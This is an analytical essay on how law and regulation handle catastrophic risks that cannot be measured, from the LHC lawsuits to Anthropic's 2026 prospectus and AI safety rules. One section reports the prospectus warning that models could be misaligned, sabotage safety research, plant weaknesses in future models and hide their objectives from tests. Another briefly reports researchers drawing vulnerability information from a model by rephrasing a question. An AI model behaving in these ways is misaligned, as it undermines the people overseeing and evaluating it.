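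Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government in Hawaii because it had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider without preparing an environmental impact statement. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2008 because the US share, less than a tenth of the cost, was too small for the environmental law to apply. In 2010 the federal appeals court ruled that Wagner had no standing, since a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. It added that CERN ran the collider, so "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth," was not attributable to the US government.

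Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint the same year. It held that the complainant still had to show a conceivable link between the experiments and the alleged harm, however large that harm was, even if it was the destruction of the Earth. This reasoning is nearly the opposite of Justice Ryan's.

None of these courts decided whether the collider was safe. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson tried to work out how a judge could have done so. Cost-benefit analysis gives absurd results when the whole planet is at stake, because any probability above zero seems to justify an injunction. Anyone with a frightening enough theory could then stop any project. Relying on expert witnesses isn't much better, because a judge can't follow the physics and nearly everyone who can has a career that depends on particle physics.

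Johnson suggested that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety claim, which judges have practice doing. They can look at how settled the underlying theory is, how likely the calculations are to contain mistakes, and whether the scientists vouching for safety have reasons to overlook a danger. In the collider's case, physicists changed their argument over the years. They first considered black holes impossible at such energies, and later argued that any that formed would evaporate or grow too slowly to matter.

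Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave this kind of doubt a mathematical form in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If *A* means that a safety argument is sound and *X* is the disaster, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*)

Suppose a report gives the risk of disaster as 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the report is badly wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. A court could use this calculation to see why it should be suspicious of a tiny reported risk, but could hardly use it to find the true risk, because the probabilities of a mistake and of disaster given a mistake are both guesses.

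AI plaintiffs are better placed than Wagner and Sancho were. CERN's scientists said the collider was safe and outsiders disagreed, whereas leaders of AI companies are among those warning of catastrophe, against their commercial interest. (Some critics think the warnings also advertise the companies' products as powerful.) The nonprofits have also sued the companies that build the models, rather than a minor funder. And AI has no equivalent of the cosmic rays, which have long caused the same kind of collisions in nature without harm.

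Johnson's method helps a court decide whom to believe. But even if the companies' admissions persuade a judge that assurances of safety are unreliable, the judge still won't know how likely a catastrophe is.

### A cancer risk of 1 in 200,000

Plaintiffs in one federal case did use a number to get into court. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that let farmers keep using some methyl bromide in 2005. This pesticide damages the ozone layer, so more of the radiation that causes skin cancer gets through.

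The federal appeals court in Washington first dismissed *NRDC v. EPA* because the rule raised a person's yearly chance of death by only about 1 in 4.2 billion. On rehearing in 2006, the court instead considered the lifetime chance of getting a non-fatal skin cancer because of the rule, which experts opposing NRDC put between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. It found that NRDC had standing because the rule could be expected to give cancer to two to four of the group's nearly half a million members.

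The pesticide was no more dangerous on rehearing than before, but the judges had switched from yearly deaths to lifetime cancers and multiplied a small individual risk by NRDC's large membership. They used the resulting number only to decide whether NRDC could sue. NRDC still lost the case, because the court held that the international decisions NRDC relied on were not enforceable in US courts.

Multiplying the risk by the number of members would not work for extinction. People get skin cancer more or less independently of each other, so if each of 490,000 members has a 1 in 200,000 risk, the chance that at least one gets it is about 91%. Extinction would kill every member at once, which an insurer would recognise as a problem of accumulation. If the chance that AI kills everyone were 1 in 200,000, the chance that at least one member dies this way would still be 1 in 200,000, however many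 members joined.

The estimates in *NRDC v. EPA* were also of the right kind because they measured how much risk one rule added. Scientists could trace a given quantity of pesticide to a thinner ozone layer, more radiation and more cancers. Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade is over 20,000 times as large as the risk in that case, but it covers all developers and all their future models. A court could do more with an estimate of the risk added by one company's next training run, even if that figure were far smaller.

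Standing has since become harder to establish in federal court. In 2007 the same appeals court said that plaintiffs who complain of increased risk must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. Public Citizen, one of the four nonprofits in the AI suit, had brought that case to challenge a rule on tyre-pressure monitors, and eventually lost for lack of standing. In 2013 the Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", although it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a substantial risk of harm.

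States can establish standing to sue more easily than private plaintiffs. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), about greenhouse gases and rising seas, the Supreme Court let a state sue and wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". If a case against an AI developer has to satisfy federal standing rules, a state attorney general will probably have a better chance than a nonprofit.

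### Probability times magnitude for investors

Securities law accommodates risks of this kind more easily. A company selling shares in the United States must tell investors about material risks, and since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the courts have judged whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied that it was discussing a merger when it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced sued, and the company argued that talks were not material until the two sides had agreed on a price. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because even an unlikely merger can be important to investors if it would transform the company.

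For a developer worth $500 billion, a 20% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit has an expected cost of $200 million. A 1% chance of an accident that costs the company $100 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion, so the accident is the more important fact even though it probably won't happen. The Court set no threshold for the product of probability and cost, and left each case to whoever decides the facts. A company has to describe the risk, but it doesn't have to publish the probability or the cost.

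Magnitude here means the size of the investor's loss, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. They lose their whole investment whether a disaster bankrupts the developer or ends humanity. AI catastrophe is therefore easy to call material under *Basic*, but the test doesn't distinguish a survivable disaster from extinction.

Share prices don't separate the two very well either, and may not reflect the risk of extinction at all. Suppose a share will pay $110 next year and a government bond will pay $105. A 10% chance that an accident ruins only the developer reduces the share's expected payment to $99 but doesn't affect the bond's, so investors will pay less for the share. A 10% chance of extinction reduces both expected payments by the same proportion, so it gives investors no reason to prefer the bond, and the share's price relative to the bond doesn't change.

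### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, ahead of a share sale that it later hoped would raise up to $64.35 billion, according to EconoTimes. Nolan reported that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Besides risks from competition and regulation, Anthropic warns that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern.

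Some of the warnings are more specific. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. If those models were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims their developers did not intend, they could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future models. Anthropic's models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". This tells an investor that the tests meant to detect the danger may be getting less reliable as the danger grows, which a general statement about extinction would not convey.

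The prospectus says that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This agrees with the earlier estimate that a million deaths would cost far more than US insurers could pay. For shareholders, the limit on insurance means the company would pay for a large enough accident from its own assets until they ran out.

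The passages Nolan quotes don't include a probability. They use the word "could", which is equally true of a 1 in 10 risk and a 1 in 10 million risk. Amodei and Hubinger, who both work at Anthropic, have each put the danger at 10% or more. It is fair to criticise the prospectus for playing down the danger, at least compared with what senior people at Anthropic say in their own names.

Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reasons to leave the numbers out. A figure in a prospectus would look like a company finding, even though it is one person's judgement and colleagues disagree with it. Investors could also read the estimates in the newspapers, and courts seldom find that a company misled anyone by omitting what was already public. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, can mislead if the company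 omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. Shareholders might have a claim if staff had unpublished test results pointing to a much higher risk than the prospectus implies. A survey of employees' private estimates would be a weaker basis for a claim.

### Warnings as a shield and as evidence

Disclosing risks gives investors a warning they can act on and helps protect the company if they later sue. Buyers can sue over a misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so companies have a strong incentive to list whatever might go wrong. If an AI accident later destroys the value of its shares, Anthropic can say that it warned investors. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2021, in a case about Google's parent company Alphabet, that a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility.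 A developer whose models have already broken into other organisations' computers could therefore mislead investors by writing only that this might happen.

Opponents can use the same words against the company in a different court. Anthropic filed an amended version of its registration statement on November 10, and two days later the nonprofits quoted its passage on insurance in their complaint as proof that Anthropic knew how large the harm could be. If a developer's models later injure someone, the victims could use its warnings to argue that it foresaw the danger and was reckless to continue, which might allow punitive damages. A developer must therefore choose between warning its shareholders too little and giving its opponents an admission. Most will probably warn in general terms and avoid numbers, which makes prospectuses a poor source of risk estimates.

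Disclosure does not oblige Anthropic to test its models more carefully or delay releasing them. Investors who find the risk unacceptable can decline to buy shares, but others may buy them instead, and declining does not make anyone safer from a catastrophe. If a developer's own accidents frightened investors, the higher cost of raising money could slow it down, but not if its shareholders expected either large profits or human extinction, because only the profits would affect what the shares are worth to them.

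## How governments justify and write rules for a risk they cannot measure

A company can warn investors about extinction without changing what it does, but a government that makes it change has to show that the change is worth the cost. US federal agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major rules for more than 40 years, and they include deaths by putting a price on small changes in people's chance of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at this amount, which the department adjusts for prices and incomes.

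### What a rule must achieve to break even

At $14.2 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4.8 quadrillion, compared with $3.4 quadrillion at the $10 million used earlier. If a rule costs *C* and might prevent a loss of *L*, it breaks even when it lowers the probability of that loss by

Δ*p* = *C* / *L*

A $50 billion rule therefore breaks even when it cuts the chance of extinction by about 1 in 97,000. Nobody has to pay the full $4.8 quadrillion, which is roughly 150 times the yearly output of the US economy. The rule costs each American $147, and the test is whether reducing their chance of dying by 1 in 97,000 is worth that much to them.

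Officials need less evidence for this test than for a forecast, because they only have to judge whether the rule's effect is above or below the threshold. The next table applies the $50 billion rule to estimates of AI risk described earlier. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods and slightly different events.

| Estimate of the risk | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
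|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts, 2022 tournament) | 0.03% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, same tournament) | 0.3% |
| 0.01% (upper limit of Yann LeCun's estimate) | 10% |
| 0.00002% (David Thorstad) | More than all of it |

The experts and the superforecasters could not persuade each other, but both should support the rule if they think it would remove 1% of the risk. Thorstad should oppose it even if it removed all of the risk.

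Break-even analysis has a precedent in counterterrorism. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a proposed US rule on the documents people need to enter the country by land. They combined a break-even test with a terrorism risk model because the data were too poor to estimate the rule's benefits. Such a model estimates the expected loss without the rule, and officials can then judge whether better documents could plausibly prevent enough of that loss to justify the rule's cost. For extinction by AI, officials would have to start from one of the disputed estimates in the table.

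The test is much harder to pass if a rule prevents only smaller disasters. A rule that costs $50 billion would have to prevent 50 accidents that cost $1 billion each. But a rule that costs $20 million would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one such accident by two percentage points. A government can therefore defend a cheap rule without mentioning extinction, but would struggle to defend a very expensive one that way.

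If extinction is included, almost any rule can pass a cost-benefit test. A rule that costs $1 trillion needs to cut the risk by only 1 in 4,800. If the government values all eight billion people at the US figure, the threshold for the $50 billion rule falls to about 1 in 2.3 million. No experiment could show that a sensible-sounding safety rule has a smaller effect than that. Opponents can use the same arithmetic. If the rule raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 97,000 because it delays a careful developer and lets a reckless one take the lead, it does $50 billion of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government must be able to explain the forecasts it acts on. Their objection applies here too, because someone still has to explain why the rule would have the required effect.

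In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), the legal scholar Daniel Farber doubts that officials would choose sensible limits for the test. He points out that an agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident may start to treat a small risk as zero. Agencies failed to anticipate that terrorists would use airliners as weapons, or that a tsunami could cause a reactor meltdown.

Officials can also go wrong by asking only whether a rule will probably pay for itself. Suppose a rule costs $50 billion and has a 95% chance of preventing $10 billion of harm and a 5% chance of preventing $2 trillion. The rule will probably cost more than the harm it prevents, but its expected benefit is about $110 billion.

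### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, is the most detailed attempt to apply the standard method to global catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They put the combined risk at about 1.85% per decade, relying mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord.

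They then list measures the US government could take for less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation runs as follows:

1. With a world population below nine billion, a catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. Cutting its likelihood by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
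2. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The measures pass the test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider this important because many arguments for preventing extinction depend on the value of all the people who might live in the future. They think a government that accepted those arguments would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and that voters would soon remove it.

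The result depends on the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend only by saying that the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. If the true reduction is 0.05 points, the benefit falls to $323 billion and the measures fail the cost-benefit test. But the other inputs are deliberately cautious. With the department's main value of a statistical life for 2021, $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, even a 0.05-point reduction would be worth about $805 billion.

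The paper offers less support for AI rules than for pandemic defences. Its itemised budget is about $320 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. That part would break even by itself if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which seems a modest goal for a decade of research. But funding research burdens only taxpayers, whereas a rule that delayed advanced AI would also delay any medicines and other benefits it might bring, and those losses should count against the rule.

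### Losses with no known limit

Cost-benefit analysis works best when analysts can ignore outcomes above some size because they are too unlikely to matter. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some dangers no such cutoff exists. If each tenfold increase in the size of a disaster makes it 100 times rarer, larger disasters add less and less to the expected loss, and leaving out the largest barely changes the total. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster only five times rarer, each step adds twice as much as the one before, so the total depends almost entirely on the largest disaster the analyst includes.

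A probability distribution has a fat tail when the odds fall only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) gave a reason to expect fat tails wherever past experience is limited. People can learn the odds of ordinary outcomes from past data, but they never see enough extreme ones to know how fast the odds fall. To allow for that ignorance, they should give extreme outcomes more weight. If the possible damage also has no known limit, and people would give up almost anything to avoid ruin, the expected loss becomes infinite.

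Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, an analyst has to put some value on the survival of civilisation, and the policy advice depends heavily on that value. In one of his examples, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. The $4.8 quadrillion in the break-even test is the same kind of value. It is finite only because the test counts only living Americans, and no data could show whether those are the right people to count.

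Critics asked whether the theorem would justify unlimited spending on every frightening possibility. Weitzman replied that each danger needs its own assessment. Records of asteroid orbits and past collisions show that the probability of a large impact is very low. Countless genetic mutations have already occurred in nature, which makes it less likely that modified crops would overrun wild plants. There was no comparable evidence to limit estimates of the damage from climate change. Across 22 studies, the average estimate gave a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than 7°C.

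His list of other possible nightmares included "runaway computer systems", but he judged climate change far more serious, admitting that this was perhaps little more than intuition. By his test, AI now looks more like climate change than like asteroids, since we have neither a long record nor a tested theory from which to estimate an upper limit on the harm it could do. But he did not know how much extra caution his theorem implied, and he noted that the proposed remedies for climate change might have fat tails too.

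### Guarding against the worst case

A government can also ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is called the maximin rule. Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, considers when this makes sense in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). He focuses on cases where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, and gives AI as a likely example.

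Sunstein accepts break-even analysis when the range of possible outcomes is bounded. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without asking which figure is likelier. Break-even analysis no longer works when a technology's possible outcomes range from enormous gains to extinction and nobody can narrow that range.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, can be applied to a risk that cannot be measured, but it often gives a bad answer. Suppose a new technology could bring anything from a gain of $2 billion a year to a loss of $10 million. A government following maximin would ban it to avoid the possible loss. Sunstein would follow the rule only if one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's, the options offer roughly similar gains, and the precaution does not itself cause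 very large losses. An earlier article, *Maximin*, concluded that the rule is generally a poor guide for regulators because it tends to make people worse off.

Better containment for AI tests meets Sunstein's conditions fairly well, since it gives up little and might prevent something terrible. A permanent ban on advanced AI fails them because it could sacrifice extraordinary gains in health and income. Maximin may not even favour the ban. If one country stops and a less careful one continues, extinction is still the worst outcome with or without the ban, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

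Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, prefers a rule that also takes the best case into account. An official chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each option the score

α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome)

Suppose allowing a technology could lead to anything from a $100 trillion loss to a $10 trillion gain, while restricting it narrows the range to between a $20 trillion loss and a $4 trillion gain. The restriction scores higher if α, the weight on the worst case, is above about 7%. This weight works much like a probability of the worst case, but the official chooses it to express caution and does not have to defend it as a forecast. That makes the official's job easier, but it won't satisfy a company that wants to know why the weight is 10% rather than 5%.

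US agencies get little help with any of this. Under the White House's 2003 guidance, agencies that cannot estimate probabilities should describe a range of plausible scenarios and consider doing more research. Farber complained that the guidance does not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them. A longer version replaced it in 2023, but the government withdrew that version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

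Sunstein's most practical objection is that precautions against speculative dangers can use up the money needed for familiar ones. If a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and spends heavily to eliminate even one, it may have nothing left for a serious hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

The break-even test hides this problem. The $50 billion AI rule just passes the test if it saves about 3,500 lives on average. If safer roads could save a life for $5 million, the same money would save 10,000 people, and the government could later count them. The AI rule would have to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 34,000 to save as many people on average.

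Shulman and Thornley's measures would save lives for less than road spending does, at about $2.2 million per expected American life saved, but only if they are right to assume a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. The objection is also weaker for regulation than for spending. When a developer pays for extra testing, the money does not come out of the roads budget, although the rule still takes up the limited time of legislators and the few officials who understand AI.

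### Separating evidence from ignorance

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks much of the trouble comes from asking experts for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The evidence guarantees a star on at least one of the six sides, so the Belief in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

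Belief measures the strength of the evidence for an event. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, and the difference between the two is ignorance. An expert can express a view of AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to one: *C* for evidence that it will happen, *N* for evidence that it won't, and *I* for what the expert doesn't know. Belief is then *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the probability is *C* / (*C* + *N*).

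Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The two groups could differ by a factor of 250 and still agree on how strong the evidence for extinction is:

| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

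Lohn made up these divisions to show what is possible, since nobody asked either group for them. If the divisions were right, the groups would be disagreeing about how much evidence there is *against* extinction, and a government could fund research on that question.

A regulator could also apply the break-even test to Belief. With a Belief of 0.05%, the $50 billion rule would have to remove about 2% of the risk, which people in both groups might accept. Lohn warns that Belief is not always a lower limit on probability, so passing this test would not prove that the rule is worthwhile. The test would still be stricter than one based on the concerned group's 25%.

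The method becomes less reliable when an analyst combines the judgments of several experts. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each expert has some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remainders represent evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard formulas the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming and that experts may be no better at judging their ignorance than at judging probabilities. But the first step takes little effort, since officials who ask for a probability can also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event.

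### Britain's reasonable worst case

Governments also prepare for disasters, often by choosing a scenario before considering its probability. Britain's National Risk Register describes each danger through a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event after officials have set aside highly unlikely variations. Officials then score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5, using measures such as deaths and economic cost, and put its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%.

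In the 2023 edition, officials assessed the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years and of attacks over two. They have no frequency data for most kinds of attack, so they judge whether anyone has the intent and ability to carry one out, and how vulnerable the target is. Specialists can agree on a likelihood band without agreeing on a number, because the bands are wide. Estimates of 1.5% and 4%, for example, fall in the same band.

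Planners can use the scenario even if they doubt the band. If 10,000 people in it need hospital treatment, planners can count the available beds and work out how many more they would need. A scenario in which a major AI provider fails for three weeks would let hospitals and banks check whether they could work without it.

Planning of this kind depends on choosing the right scenario. The 2017 register estimated that, in the worst case, a new infectious disease could kill up to 100 people in Britain, and pandemic influenza, which it listed separately, up to 750,000. COVID-19 was a new disease that spread like influenza, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the country. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

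The word "reasonable" also excludes the extreme outcomes that worried Weitzman. Excluding them makes sense when a government is deciding how many hospital beds to keep, because no country can keep enough for every imaginable disaster, but it makes less sense when the government is deciding whether to permit an activity that might cause such a disaster. The 2023 register listed AI among long-term "chronic" risks, which it described without placing them on the grid of likelihood and impact.

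### Rules without an agreed probability

Legislators have avoided the problem differently, by writing rules that apply whatever the probability is. The main rules for frontier AI start from the amount of computing used to train a model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training calculations that bring a model under the rules | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption |
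| Harm the rules are meant to prevent | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | The same | Four named risks, with no casualty or dollar figure |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion determine which dangers a developer's safety plan and reports must cover. They do not trigger a penalty when a disaster happens. A company can find out whether the California law applies to it by counting calculations, without having to judge how dangerous AI is.

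These state laws were not based on a catastrophe model. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report recommended more openness, outside scrutiny and incident reporting, and SB 53 followed in 2025. New York's legislature also voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, in that case of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The governor agreed to sign the act only if it was amended to drop the ban. In both states, political judgement decided the outcome, and duties to publish and report replaced a standard that would have required someone to decide how much risk is too much.

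This was a reasonable choice for a legislature with poor evidence. Reporting costs developers little, so a small reduction in the chance of a $1 billion accident is enough to justify it. Incident reports should also provide the record of near misses that insurers and regulators now lack. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027.

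A developer can obey the law and still release a model that its own staff consider dangerous, because the state does not say how much risk a safety plan may accept. The computing power used to train a model is also a crude guide to its danger. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer calculations, so a new model just below the threshold may be more dangerous than an older one above it.

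The EU's code, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A developer must define levels of risk for these dangers, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and state which levels it considers acceptable. The developer then tests the model, allows a safety margin for errors in the tests, and must not release the model if the risk is unacceptable. The code also calls for the probability and severity of harm, but a developer may give them in words instead of numbers.

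Test results can therefore stop a release under the code, which they can't do directly under either state law. This is the code's main advantage, because tests provide evidence about a particular model and the EU's AI Office can question them. But the developer itself decides which risks are acceptable, and someone inside the company still has to judge how likely misuse is, even if they never state the probability as a number. Meta declined to sign the code, and developers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the act.

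### The US actions of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government began to intervene before and after individual AI model releases. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice.

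Testing a model before release lets government specialists use classified weapons knowledge that no company has, and act while the model is still under one company's control. It does not require an estimate of extinction risk, because officials can check whether the model helps with a particular kind of attack.

What happens after the test is less clear. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without a published threshold, a developer cannot know in advance which results would delay its model. Outsiders can't tell whether a decision was based on test results or political considerations.

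The government's other action that month was mandatory. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays press reports that a finding by Amazon researchers prompted the order. The researchers had reportedly tested Fable 5 after its release and found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities from it by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House.

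If those reports are right, a test result started the process but was a weak basis for the order. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would give the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that writes secure code. As in the earlier misuse formula, the risk from a model depends on how much help it adds. If another model on sale already gives attackers the same help, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents almost no harm. It also takes a tool away from companies that use such models to find flaws in their own software.

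Political motives were hard to rule out. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it sells competing models. The government had blacklisted Anthropic in March after a dispute over military use of its models. When the order took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day showed the military had been right to drop the company. None of this proves that the security concern was a pretext, and some reports said Amazon had gone to Anthropic first.

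The best argument for the order is that officials could reverse it. Anthropic's customers got the models back on July 1, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital carried out with a model's help. If the 19-day withdrawal cost customers $1 billion, it would have broken even by lowering the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. That is a reasonable bet only if a new model gives attackers abilities they lacked.

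Officials could have checked which was true by giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks. They would have had to make that comparison if a public rule had let the government withdraw a model only when it helped attackers substantially more than models already on sale. Chris Wysopal, a security executive who signed the letter, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding.
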